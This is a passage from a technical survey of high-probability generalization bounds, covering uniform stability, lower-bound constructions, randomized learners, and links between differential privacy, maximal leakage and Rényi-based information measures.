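**Splitting off single examples.** Let ζᵢ be the average of gᵢ given Zᵢ alone, and let hᵢ = gᵢ − ζᵢ. The ζᵢ are independent, have mean zero and are at most 1 in absolute value, so the p-th moment of their sum is at most √(2pn). This is the ordinary sampling error. The remainder hᵢ has mean zero both given Zᵢ and given all the other examples.

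**Random signs.** Suppose first that the data are n independent fair signs εᵢ = ±1. Since hᵢ has mean zero over εᵢ, it equals εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is a function of the other signs. The function qᵢ also has mean zero. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ. The aim is to bound E[exp(t|F|)] by a constant when t = c/(2nγ), where c = 1/(2e + 2) ≈ 0.13. Since |F|^p is at most (p/(et))^p · exp(t|F|), this would bound ‖F‖_p by a constant times p/t, which is of order pnγ.

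The proof bounds exp(tF) by a product of terms √(1 + 2thᵢ) and a correction that depends on t²Σhᵢ². The correction has little effect on the bound because Σhᵢ² has mean at most n²γ² and, by McDiarmid's inequality, is unlikely to be much larger. It remains to bound the expectation of Π(1 + εᵢaᵢ), where aᵢ = 2tqᵢ has absolute value at most c and changes only slightly when one of the other signs flips. If the aᵢ were constants, this expectation would be 1.

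To handle aᵢ that vary, the proof turns the expectation into a counting problem:

1. Draw U₁, …, Uₙ independently and uniformly from [−1, 1]. Define a random map that sends a sign vector x to the vector whose i-th entry is +1 if Uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise.
2. The map leaves x fixed with probability Π(1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. Adding this up over all 2ⁿ sign vectors gives the expectation of the product, which is therefore the expected number N of fixed points.
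3. Suppose x is a fixed point, and let y differ from it in k places. For y to be fixed too, Uᵢ must fall between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y) in each of those k places. These intervals have length at most 2c(k − 1)/n, so the probability is at most (2c(k − 1)/((1 − c)n))^k.
4. There are at most (en/k)^k ways to choose the k places. The powers of n cancel, and the sum over k is a convergent series with a value K below 2, whatever n is.
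5. So E[N(N − 1)] ≤ K · E[N]. Since N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2, it follows that E[N] ≤ 2/(2 − K), a constant of about 6.4.

For general data, the proof draws an independent second sample, pairs each Zᵢ with its counterpart Zᵢ′, and uses a random sign to choose one member of each pair. The chosen examples have the same distribution as the original sample. Once the pairs are fixed, only the signs are random, so the result for signs applies to the differences in hᵢ between the two members of pair i. These differences may lack the second kind of zero mean, because averaging over the signs of fixed pairs differs from averaging over the data. The proof subtracts the leftover mean and bounds it separately with McDiarmid's inequality.

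Altogether the sum of the hᵢ has p-th moment at most 32pnγ. Adding the sampling error and the 2γ from the reduction gives, for every p ≥ 2,

‖gen‖_p ≤ (32p + 2)γ + √(2p/n) ≤ 33pγ + √(2p/n).

For losses in [0, L], the last term becomes L√(2p/n). By the conversion above, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|gen(W, S)| ≤ e(33γ log(1/δ) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n)),

for δ ≤ e⁻², and with log(e²/δ) in place of log(1/δ) for any δ. The term γ log(1/δ) is optimal in general, up to the constant.

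### The five bounds side by side

At γ = 1/n and a fixed δ, all five bounds fall like 1/√n. They differ at γ = 1/√n. The last two columns of the table give the number of examples needed to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, using the published constants. (The first two bounds cover only positive gaps, which makes little difference.)

| Bound | Order | At γ = 1/√n, fixed δ | Examples, γ = 1/n | Examples, γ = 1/√n |
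|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | (γ√n + 1/√n) · √log(1/δ) | constant | 6,200 | no number suffices |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √((γ + 1/n) log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) | 305,000 | 41 billion |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | (log n)²/√n | 366,000 | 1.7 trillion |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | (log n)/√n | 556,000 | 235 billion |
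| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1/√n | 41,500 | 157 million |

A hypothesis fixed in advance needs 726 examples. For very stable algorithms, the oldest bound is still the best by a wide margin. Its stability term is about γ√(2n log(1/δ)), compared with 90γ log(1/δ) for the newest bound, from 2026. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the newer term is smaller only when n is above about 56,000. Even when γ = 0, the 2026 bound is 5.4 times as large as Hoeffding's because of the conversion from moments.

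For γ = 1/√n, the rows with explicit constants don't rank in the order of their rates. The 2019 bound has a better rate than the 2018 bound but needs 40 times as many examples at this threshold, because its logarithms and constants multiply to more than 100,000. Bousquet and colleagues advised keeping the 2018 bound because it depends on δ only through √log(1/δ). That advantage no longer matters in practice, since the 2026 bound, with the published constants, is smaller whenever the 2018 bound is below 1.

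Still, 157 million examples is a lot for a gap of 0.1. The 2026 result improves the rate, but it gives no useful guarantee to a practitioner with 10,000 examples and γ = 0.01.

### Low risk and unequal influence

In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, gave a second proof, which lowers the constant for the sum of the hᵢ only from 32 to 30 but extends the result in other directions. One is a sampling term that depends on the variance of the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is at most of order

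γ log(1/δ) + √(V log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of ℓ(W, Z) over new examples Z, with W held fixed. For losses in [0, 1], V is at most L(W)(1 − L(W)). A hypothesis with a population risk of 0.01 therefore has a standard deviation below 0.1, where the earlier bound allowed for 1. If the risk and γ are both of order 1/n, so is the whole bound at fixed δ.

The new theorem also lets examples differ in influence. If replacing the j-th example changes the loss by at most γⱼ, the bound uses the root mean square of the γⱼ instead of the largest. For example, one pass of stochastic gradient descent with step size 1/√j at step j, on a loss smooth enough to allow a first step of size 1, has γⱼ = 2/√j. The largest value is 2, which is useless as a stability parameter for a loss in [0, 1], but at n = 10,000 the root mean square is 0.063.

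For losses that are themselves λ-strongly convex and 1-Lipschitz, the same work bounds the excess risk, which is the population risk of the output minus the lowest possible population risk. The minimizer of the training loss, with no regularizer added, has excess risk at most of order log(1/δ)/(λn). Researchers had known since 2009 that the expected excess risk is of order 1/(λn), but Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of only 1/(λnδ). A 2021 result had replaced the 1/δ with log n · log(1/δ). The excess risk can fall faster than the gap, which has sampling error of order 1/√n, because the output and the best hypothesis share much of that error and it cancels when we compare them.

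## Uniform stability: lower bounds and randomized algorithms

For a γ-uniformly stable algorithm, the 2026 upper bound on the gap is of order γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n). The sampling term √(log(1/δ)/n) is unavoidable, since even a hypothesis fixed in advance can have a gap that large. Showing that the stability term is also unavoidable requires a stable algorithm with bounded loss that still overfits by about γ log(1/δ) with probability δ. Below, p = log(1/δ), so the failure probability is e^(−p), and losses lie in [0, 1].

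### A lower bound without a learner

Bousquet and colleagues came close with an example for the weakly interacting functions gᵢ to which they had reduced the problem. Let the data be fair signs ε₁, …, εₙ with sum Y, and let

gᵢ = εᵢ + γεᵢ · (sum of the other signs).

Each gᵢ has mean zero over εᵢ, and flipping another sign changes it by 2γ, as the reduction requires. The functions add up to Y + γ(Y² − n). With probability roughly e^(−p), Y is of order √(pn), which makes the sum divided by n of order γp + √(p/n). This holds for p between a constant and n, so these properties of the gᵢ alone cannot give a better upper bound.

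But no learner with a loss in [0, 1] produces these functions, because its gᵢ would satisfy |gᵢ| ≤ 1. Here gᵢ can reach 1 + γ(n − 1), which is about 101 at n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01. Bousquet and colleagues therefore asked whether an actual stable algorithm could have the same tail.

Dewasurendra (2026) explains in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* why clipping the example to the allowed range fails. Suppose a learner predicts with amplitude γY and the loss is linear. The gap is then γY²/n, the product of the amplitude and the sample bias Y/n. At probability e^(−p), the amplitude is about γ√(pn) and the bias is about √(p/n), so the gap is about γp. The amplitude exceeds the range of the loss once p > 1/(γ²n), which is also where γp exceeds √(p/n), so clipping removes the part of the tail in question.

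### A learner that remembers directions

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) gave the first lower bound for an actual learner with a bounded loss. Each example is a vector along one of 4n² coordinate axes, in either direction, and the task is to predict that vector. For each axis, the learner predicts a short vector, of length proportional to γ, in the direction of the training examples on that axis.

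This does not help on new data, because both directions are equally likely. On the training data, it moves every prediction closer to its target by an amount of order γ, provided that no two examples share an axis. Half of the axes carry vectors twice as long as the others, and a sample with more short vectors than expected has an unusually low training loss. Together, the two effects make the gap at least γ/4 + 1/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64.

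So no bound can be smaller than order γ + 1/√n. But at δ = 3/64, log(1/δ) is only about 3, and Liu and Lu left open how the bound depends on δ when δ is small.

### Many rare features

Dewasurendra obtains the product γp from a different pair of factors, an amplitude of order γp and a bias bounded below by a constant. The amplitude then stays within the range of the loss until γp is of order 1, where every bound is trivial.

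1. **Features.** Every input contains a long list of independent fair signs, called features. A feature's score is the sum of its values over the training examples. A score of n/4 means that the feature equals +1 on 5/8 of the sample, though on only half of the population. A given feature scores this high with a probability q of at most e^(−n/32). The construction therefore uses about 8e^(−p/2)/q features, so that one of them is extreme with probability of about 8e^(−p/2).
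2. **The ramp.** The learner gives each feature a weight. The weight is zero until the score comes within p/8 of n/4, then rises in a straight line to γp/16. Replacing one example changes a score by at most 2 and a weight by at most γ. Starting the ramp slightly early costs little, since the expected number of features with any weight at all is at most 8e^(−3p/8), or 0.02 at p = 16.
3. **The symmetrized maximum.** Adding up the weighted features would not be stable, because one example can shift many weights at once. Instead, the learner computes max_j aⱼxⱼ − max_j (−aⱼxⱼ), where the xⱼ are the features of the test input and the aⱼ their weights. However many features there are, this quantity is at most twice the largest weight, and it changes by at most twice the largest change in a weight. Flipping every xⱼ reverses its sign, so its average over new inputs is exactly zero.
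4. **The gap.** If a single feature has weight a and the rest have none, the symmetrized maximum equals a·xⱼ for that feature. It then averages at least a/4 over the training examples. The learner predicts 1/2 minus a quarter of this quantity, every label is 0, and the loss is the absolute error. The training loss is therefore below the population loss by at least a/16 = γp/256.

A ramp built for one p is too low for much larger values of p. Dewasurendra therefore combines groups of features, each with its own ramp, for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on, up to the smaller of n/64 and 1/γ. When a feature in one group is extreme, the groups for larger p are almost always inactive. The groups for smaller p may be active, but their weights are at most a quarter as large, so the average over the sample is still at least 3a/32.

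The learner also uses a memory similar to Liu and Lu's to handle values of p below 16. An independent random sign in each example shifts the loss up or down by 1/4, which produces the ordinary sampling error. Since 8e^(−p/2) is much larger than e^(−p), an extreme feature and a large sampling error can occur together often enough.

The theorem states that there are positive constants c₀ and c₁ such that, for every sufficiently large n and every γ ≤ 1, one distribution and one deterministic γ-uniformly stable algorithm satisfy

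P(gen(W, S) ≥ c₁ · min{1, γp + √(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p)

for all p from 1 to c₀n. The learner does not depend on p, so a single problem has the worst possible tail at every confidence level in this range. With c₀ = 1/64, the largest value the proof considers, the range at n = 10,000 extends to failure probabilities near 10⁻⁶⁸.

### One ramp for every confidence level

In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a simpler construction that works for every n ≥ 1 and every p ≥ 1, with c₁ = 1/256. For n ≥ 256, it uses one group of features and one ramp, which starts when a feature is positive on more than three quarters of the sample. With probability at least 15/16, no feature passes this threshold. The probability that exactly one feature passes it, and by at least r examples, is at least 1/(64 · 8^(r−1)). Each further example raises the weight by γ/2, until the weight reaches 1/8. The probability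 of a gap proportional to γr therefore shrinks by a factor of at most 8 each time r increases by one, so the tail is linear in log(1/δ).

Because their features are only pairwise independent, the problem is much smaller. There are at most 2ⁿ possible examples, so n bits are enough to describe one.

The worst-case threshold is now known up to constant factors, but the constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart. At n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the lower bound is 0.0007, while the upper bound from the same work is above 1.

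### What the lower bound rules out

Dewasurendra's learner is artificial. At n = 4,096, the group for p = 16 alone has about 10⁵⁵ features. The design needs at least e^(n/64) features in that group, because each is so rarely extreme. Dewasurendra does not claim that other designs need so many. The learner also isn't designed to minimize its loss, since always predicting 0 would give zero loss.

The theorem still holds as a statement about uniform stability, which doesn't limit the number of features or require sensible predictions. Many analyses of optimizers prove a value of γ and then apply a general theorem that uses only γ and the range of the loss. The bound in any such theorem must contain the term γ log(1/δ). For the regularized learner with γ = 1/√n, this term is larger than the sampling term by a factor of √log(1/δ), or 3.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. The tail of regularized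 risk minimization or gradient descent may well be lighter, but proving this requires another property of the algorithm or the data.

### What extra assumptions buy

**A Bernstein condition.** In 2021, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy bounded the excess risk under a condition that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen restate and slightly weaken. For every hypothesis w there must be a best hypothesis u such that

E[(ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(u, Z))²] ≤ B · (L(w) − L(u)).

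A nearly optimal hypothesis must therefore have nearly the same loss as an optimal one on individual examples. The condition compares two losses because, with noisy labels, even the best hypothesis's loss can vary greatly from example to example.

In outline, let x be the excess risk of a hypothesis that minimizes the training loss. Bernstein's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, gives a sampling error of order √(Bx log(1/δ)/n) when we compare this hypothesis with u. So x ≤ a + √(bx), where b is of order B log(1/δ)/n and a collects the stability term and a remainder of order log(1/δ)/n. Since √(bx) ≤ (b + x)/2, it follows that x ≤ 2a + b. The result is an excess risk of order

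(γ log n + (1 + B)/n) · log(1/δ),

and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove the log n. For λ-strongly convex, 1-Lipschitz losses, B is 2/λ. The stability term is still there, so the rate is 1/n only if γ is of order 1/n, and a learner with γ = 1/√n gains nothing in the rate.

Even faster rates are possible in special cases. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*, obtain an excess risk of order (log n)²/n² for smooth, Lipschitz losses under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which bounds the excess risk by a multiple of the squared gradient norm. If stability keeps the population gradient within order 1/n of zero, this bound is of order 1/n². The rate also requires very little noise. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that without such a restriction on the noise, the rate 1/n² cannot hold in general, even for smooth, strongly convex losses and exact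 minimization.

**Pointwise stability.** Fan and Lei (2024) introduced the refinement that replaces γ with the root mean square of the examples' individual parameters γⱼ, but their stability term still had a factor of log n. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) describes their condition as a weaker assumption with similarly tight bounds.

**Unbounded losses.** All these bounds require a bounded loss. A 2026 result by Qianqian Lei and colleagues, which Dewasurendra summarizes, allows the effect of replacing an example to be random and unbounded, as long as some of its moments are finite. The resulting tail bound has an additional term that decays only polynomially.

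Such a term is necessary even for a hypothesis fixed in advance. Suppose its loss exceeds x with probability x^(−4) for all x ≥ 1. In a sample of 10,000 examples, a single loss of about 1,000 moves the average by 0.1, and the sample contains a loss that large with probability about 10⁻⁸. To make failure 10,000 times rarer, we would have to allow the average to deviate about ten times as far.

### Averaging over the coins

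Most training procedures make random choices, such as the order of the examples, and there are several ways to define stability for them. The simplest definition requires that replacing one training example change the loss at any test point, averaged over the random choices, by at most γ. This averaged loss is a deterministic function of the sample, so all the bounds for deterministic algorithms apply to it. But *L₂-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Yuan and Li, 2023) points out that the bounds then limit the generalization gap averaged over the random choices. This is a PAC-Bayesian guarantee, and the gap in a single run can far exceed the bound.

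Suppose the labels are 0 or 1, the inputs are continuous and the loss is the absolute error. An algorithm predicts 1/2 on every input outside its training set. For the training inputs, it tosses one fair coin and returns either all the correct labels or all the wrong ones. The loss averaged over the coin is 1/2 for every training set and every test point, so γ = 0. But the generalization gap in each run is either 1/2 or −1/2.

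A stronger definition prevents this cancellation by comparing two runs with the same coins and requiring the root mean square of the change in loss to be at most γ. In the example, γ is then 1, because changing a training label reverses the prediction at that input whichever way the coin lands. Under this definition, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the root mean square over the coins of the gap is of order γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

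That is still an average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap in a single run exceeds 1/√δ times its root mean square with probability at most δ, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ this factor is 1,000. The rare leaker, whose gap is 1 in one run out of a hundred, shows that the gap in a single run can be much larger than its root mean square.

### Fixing the coins

Suppose the algorithm's coins are independent of the sample and, with probability at least 1 − δ′, take a setting for which the algorithm is γ-uniformly stable. Fixing the coins makes the algorithm deterministic, so for each such setting the deterministic bound applies and fails with probability at most δ over the sample. For a single draw of the sample and the coins, the bound therefore fails with probability at most δ + δ′.

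Stochastic gradient descent on a smooth convex loss can meet this condition. Its γ is at most twice the largest sum of step sizes taken on any one example. In a single pass with constant step size, every order of the examples gives the same γ, so δ′ = 0. Suppose instead that n = 10,000 and the algorithm takes 10,000 steps of size r, drawing an example at random for each. Each example then appears once on average, and the coin-averaged γ is 2r. Some examples will appear several times, but the probability that any appears more than 12 times is below 10⁻⁶, so the condition holds with γ = 24r and δ′ = 10⁻⁶.

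Step sizes that shrink over time are harder to handle, because whichever example comes first has a large effect. In *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L₂-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms*, Yuan and Li (2022) consider it unclear whether useful values of γ and δ′ exist here. For a single pass over a smooth convex loss, pointwise stability resolves the difficulty, because reordering the examples only permutes the γⱼ, so their root mean square is the same for every setting of the coins.

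An older approach, due to Elisseeff and colleagues (2005), treats the coins like additional data. Suppose they consist of T independent parts, and changing any one part changes the loss by at most ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most of order

γ + ((1 + nγ)/√n + ρ√T) · √log(1/δ).

This has the form of McDiarmid's inequality for n + T independent variables. It requires γ to be much smaller than 1/√n and ρ much smaller than 1/√T. Yuan and Li note that ρ can be of constant order for gradient descent with shrinking steps on a non-convex loss.

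### Boosting confidence by subbagging

Yuan and Li's own method needs a much weaker property, L₂-stability. Replacing one training example must change the loss by at most γ in root mean square, where the average runs over the sample, the coins and the test point. The worst sample no longer matters, but γ now depends on the unknown data distribution. They prove that the expected absolute gap is then at most 3γ + 2/√n. Markov's inequality would turn this into a tail bound with a factor of 1/δ, which they avoid by changing the algorithm:

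1. Split the sample into K equal parts, with K of order log(1/δ), and run the algorithm on each part with fresh coins.
2. For each resulting hypothesis, compare its average loss on its own part with its average loss on the rest of the sample.
3. Return the hypothesis for which the two averages are closest.

The gap of any one run exceeds e times its mean with probability at most 1/e. The runs are independent, so all K of them fail in this way with probability at most e^(−K), which is about 10⁻⁷ for K = 16. For each hypothesis, the rest of the sample serves as a test set, so the comparison in step 2 reliably identifies one with a small gap on its own part. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap on the whole sample is then of order

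(1/K) · (γ′ + √(K/n)) + √(log(K/δ)/n),

where γ′ is the L₂-stability of the algorithm on samples of size n/K. For stochastic gradient descent with step sizes proportional to 1/√t at step t, a smooth convex loss and about n steps, the bound is of order (√log n + log(1/δ))/√n.

The factor 1/K makes this bound look stronger than it is. The returned hypothesis was trained on only one of the K parts, so with K = 16 the other 15/16 of the sample is held-out data. Even the memorizer would have a gap of 1/16, because it has loss 0 on its own part and loss 1 on everything else.

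The hypothesis is also trained on fewer examples, 625 instead of 10,000 in this case. Yuan and Li's excess risk bound for a modified selection rule reflects this disadvantage. It is of order γ′ + √(log(K/δ)/n) plus the expected optimization error, and the stability term no longer has the factor 1/K.

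## What each route assumes and which conditions imply which

The four routes differ in whether they constrain the output or only the loss, and in what they require of the data, the loss and the algorithm.

| Condition | Where the proof uses independent examples | Loss | Must the algorithm be random? | Constrains | Data distributions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-information | Hoeffding's inequality | bounded or sub-Gaussian | no | output | the one that produced the data |
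| Alpha-mutual information, finite order | Hoeffding's inequality | bounded or sub-Gaussian | no | output | the one that produced the data |
| Maximal leakage | Hoeffding's inequality | bounded or sub-Gaussian | no | output | all with the same support |
| Differential privacy, through max-information | Hoeffding's inequality and the bound on max-information | bounded or sub-Gaussian | yes, if the output depends on the data | output | all |
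| Uniform stability | throughout | bounded | no | loss | all |

Hoeffding's inequality, McDiarmid's inequality and the proof for pure privacy require the examples to be independent but not identically distributed. When the distributions differ, the bounds compare the training loss with the average of the n expected losses, which is useful only if future data come from the same mixture of distributions.

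A user can verify differential privacy or uniform stability with a proof about the algorithm alone, because both conditions compare its behavior on fixed samples. Max-information and I_α also depend on the data distribution, which is usually unknown.

### A chain of information measures

Writing the Rényi divergence as an average over the joint distribution,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[R^(α−1)],

shows that exp(D_α) is the power mean of order α − 1 of the density ratio R. Power means never decrease as their order grows, so D_α is at most D_∞, the pure max-information. I_α minimizes the same divergence over output laws. Hence, for every α > 1,

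pure max-information ≥ D_α ≥ I_α.

Leakage is also at most the pure max-information, because the average of r(W), the largest density ratio at output W, cannot exceed its maximum. Leakage is at least D₂, because R ≤ r(W) gives exp(D₂) = E_P[R] ≤ E[r(W)] = exp(ℒ).

For the approximate version, we can start from the tail bound P(R > t) ≤ exp((α − 1)(D_α − log t)). Setting the right-hand side equal to β and applying the strong converse lemma gives

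k ≤ D_α + log(1/β)/(α − 1),

where k is the β-approximate max-information. At α = 2, the inequality D₂ ≤ ℒ turns this into

k ≤ ℒ + log(1/β).

Esposito and colleagues also prove the leakage bound, but as part of a more general lemma, k ≤ ((α − 1)/α) I_α + log(1/β) for every α > 1. The lemma is false for finite α. Suppose the sample is uniform over a million values and the algorithm returns the sample. Then I_α is 13.8 nats at every order. With β = 0.01, the event S = W implies that k is at least log(0.99 · 10⁶), also about 13.8. But the lemma would imply k ≤ 11.5 for α = 2, and k ≤ 4.6 as α approaches 1. The error is in bounding E_P[R] by the sum of the power means m_α(w), which is correct only in the limit α = ∞.

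A bound in terms of I_α does exist, but it costs more. Let Q* be the output law that attains the minimum in I_α. Then R is the density ratio computed with Q* in place of the true law, multiplied by Q*(W)/P(W). The factor Q*(W)/P(W) has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 2/β with probability at most β/2. The tail bound, with I_α in place of D_α, controls the other factor at the same level. Together they give

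k ≤ I_α + (α/(α − 1)) log(2/β).

### What privacy implies about leakage

Pure ε-differential privacy limits the max-information to nε, which limits the leakage to nε as well, though the leakage is often much smaller. For example, an algorithm that publishes an average loss with Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε) is ε-private, and its leakage is at most log(1 + nε/2). When n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 5.5 nats, while nε is 500.

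For other private algorithms, leakage is of order nε. The algorithm that returns n coin-flip labels after flipping each with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) leaks about ε/2 nats per label, or 247 nats in total. At a slack of 5 × 10⁻⁷, its approximate max-information is at most 16.6 nats, because the contributions of independent examples mostly cancel. This cancellation does not reduce leakage, which does not depend on the sample's probabilities.

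Approximate differential privacy does not bound leakage. For example, if each record can take M values, an algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ_dp has leakage log(1 + nδ_dp(M − 1)), which grows without limit as M grows.

### Typicality bounds for records with few values

When each example can take only v values, Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, obtain bounds on the leakage that grow only logarithmically with n. They assume that reordering the examples does not change the distribution of the output. The output then depends on the sample only through how often each value occurs. At most (n + 1)^(v−1) different lists of counts are possible, so

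ℒ ≤ (v − 1) log(n + 1),

whether or not the algorithm is private. Pure privacy allows a coarser count:

1. Cut the range of each of the first v − 1 counts into t intervals. This produces at most t^(v−1) cells. Choose one representative sample from each nonempty cell.
2. At most (v − 1)n/t replacements turn any sample into the representative of its cell. By privacy, P(w | s) is therefore at most exp((v − 1)nε/t) times the largest P(w | s₀) among the representatives s₀.
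3. Add this up over all outputs w. The sum of the largest probabilities is at most the number of cells, so ℒ ≤ (v − 1)(nε/t + log t).
4. For 1/n < ε ≤ 1, let t be nε rounded up. Then

ℒ ≤ (v − 1)(1 + log(nε + 1)).

At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is 7.2 nats for each possible record value beyond the first. The total is smaller than nε, which is 500 nats, when records have at most 70 possible values. Six yes-or-no attributes stay within that limit with 64 combinations, but seven exceed it with 128. The privacy version improves on the plain count only when ε is below about 1/e.

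For fixed v and ε, the bound on the gap goes to zero as n grows, whereas the max-information bound still contains the privacy term ε/4. This is consistent with the noisy-label example, which showed that ε/4 is optimal in general, because each label in that example belongs to its own input, so either the order matters or the number of possible records grows with n.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund used the same kind of counting in 2021 to bound mutual information. The leakage version is more useful here because it gives a single-draw bound.

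### From privacy to stability

Privacy also implies uniform stability of the loss averaged over the algorithm's coins. Fix a test point z and two neighboring samples, and let a and b be the expected losses at z after training on each. The mean of a loss in [0, 1] is the integral of P(ℓ > u) over u from 0 to 1. Privacy bounds every probability in that integral, so a ≤ e^ε · b + δ_dp. Since b ≤ 1,

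γ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ_dp.

We can do better by applying the same inequality to 1 − ℓ with the samples exchanged, which gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ_dp. Adding the two inequalities and solving for a − b yields

γ ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ_dp)/(e^ε + 1).

For pure privacy at ε = 0.05, the bound on γ is 0.025 instead of 0.051. But privacy also gives a guarantee for a single draw of the algorithm's output, which does not follow from a γ averaged over the algorithm's randomness.

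### Conditions that do not imply each other

Empirical risk minimization, which returns the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, can leak very little and still be unstable. One example is an algorithm that takes a majority vote of the training labels and predicts the winning label everywhere. It has two possible outputs, so its leakage is at most log 2. Near a tie, changing one label can switch the prediction and change the loss by 1 at every test point, so γ = 1. With 10,000 fair labels, an exact tie occurs in fewer than 1% of samples, but uniform stability depends on the worst-case sample. The algorithm also isn't usefully private, because it is deterministic.

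In the other direction, consider a regularized learner whose hypothesis w and examples z are vectors in the unit ball, with loss ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩. The minimizer of the training loss is the sample mean. Replacing one example moves the mean by at most 2/n and changes the loss at any test point by at most 4/n, so the learner is very stable. But if the examples have a continuous distribution, the event that W equals the mean of S has probability 1 under the joint distribution of S and W and probability 0 under the product of their marginals. As Esposito and colleagues note, I_α is infinite for every α ≥ 1 in such cases. The β-approximate max-information is also infinite for every β < 1.

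The infinite value comes from the mean's unlimited decimal precision, which hardly affects predictions. A stable learner's information is not necessarily confined to those extra digits. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) studies what the losses alone reveal. For each of n pairs of candidate examples, a fair coin flip determines which one goes into the training sample. An observer sees only the difference between the learner's losses on the two candidates.

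Suppose the candidates are random sign vectors, scaled to length 1, with dimension at least of order n. The sample mean's loss is then about 1/n lower on the training example than on its partner, and the noise in this difference is at most of order 1/n. A change of 1/n in the loss is tiny for the purposes of stability, but each difference reveals a constant fraction of a bit about which candidate the learner trained on, so the n pairs together reveal on the order of n bits.

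Yueksel proves that, on a family of such problems, every learner whose expected excess risk is of order 1/n reveals on the order of n bits through its loss differences for at least one distribution. Such a learner also cannot be strongly private, because ε must be at least some constant unless δ_dp is at least of order 1/n.

Adding Gaussian noise can make the sample mean private, because the mean moves by at most 2/n when one data point changes, but the typical length of the noise vector grows with the dimension. At n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ_dp = 10⁻¹¹, the standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.029 in each coordinate. The noise vector then has a typical length of 0.09 in 10 dimensions and 2.9 in 10,000 dimensions, which is larger than the diameter of the unit ball.

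Either of leakage and approximate max-information can also be small while the other is large. The earlier example of a single bit that equals 1 with probability 2β has leakage log 2, but its approximate max-information k is at least log(1/(4β)). The term log(1/β) in the bound k ≤ ℒ + log(1/β) is therefore necessary, up to an additive constant. With enough slack, the rare leaker has essentially zero approximate max-information, while its leakage grows with the number of possible samples, N. Its mutual information can't be quite as large, because Rogers and colleagues show that for small β, and k not too close to zero, mutual information is at most 2k plus a term of order β log(N/β).

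### Post-processing

Post-processing cannot increase the max-information, I_α, the leakage or the privacy parameters, but it can destroy uniform stability. For example, if a stable real-valued score is post-processed by taking its sign, a tiny change in a score near zero can flip the predicted label and change the 0–1 loss by 1.

### Adaptive composition

Now let one algorithm return W₁, and let a later algorithm return W₂ after seeing both S and W₁. The density ratio of the pair splits into two factors:

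R = [P(w₁ | s)/P(w₁)] · [P(w₂ | s, w₁)/P(w₂ | w₁)].

The denominator P(w₂ | w₁) averages over the distribution of the sample given w₁, which may differ greatly from the original distribution. A bound on the later algorithm must therefore hold for this conditional distribution. If the bound holds for every distribution of the sample, including those with dependent examples, then the values of k add up, and so do the slacks β.

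Running two algorithms in sequence can reveal far more about the sample if the later algorithm's information bound holds only on the original distribution. In one example, the sample consists of 10,000 fair bits, and the earlier algorithm returns the first 20. The later algorithm receives a 20-bit string and returns the whole sample if the sample starts with that string, or a blank if it doesn't. For any fixed string, a match has probability below 10⁻⁶, so on the original distribution the later algorithm has essentially no approximate max-information at β = 10⁻⁶ and less than 0.01 bits of mutual information. But when the later algorithm receives the earlier one's output, the string always matches and it returns the whole sample.

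**Leakage.** Maximal leakage avoids this problem because it depends only on the support of the data distribution, and learning w₁ can only shrink the support. Esposito and colleagues show that leakages add up. The proof takes one line:

Σ max_s P(w₁ | s)P(w₂ | s, w₁) ≤ Σ_w₁ max_s P(w₁ | s) · Σ_w₂ max_s P(w₂ | s, w₁),

where the sum on the left runs over both outputs. In the example, the leakages are 20 bits and about 9,980 bits, which correctly add up to 10,000.

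**Finite orders.** In the August 2026 version of their survey, Esposito and colleagues write that the literature does not discuss adaptive composition of I_α, apart from a special case of maximal leakage. Bounds that hold for every data distribution on a finite set of samples add under adaptive composition. If the first algorithm has such a bound c₁, some output law Q₁ satisfies D_α(P(· | s)‖Q₁) ≤ c₁ for every sample s. If the second algorithm has such a bound c₂ for each first output w₁, then for each w₁ some law Q₂ satisfies the same inequality with c₂. With Q₁ and Q₂ together as the reference law for the pair, the sum over the second output w₂ contributes a factor of at most exp((α − 1)c₂) for each w₁, and the sum over w₁ contributes at most exp((α − 1)c₁), so I_α for the pair is at most c₁ + c₂.

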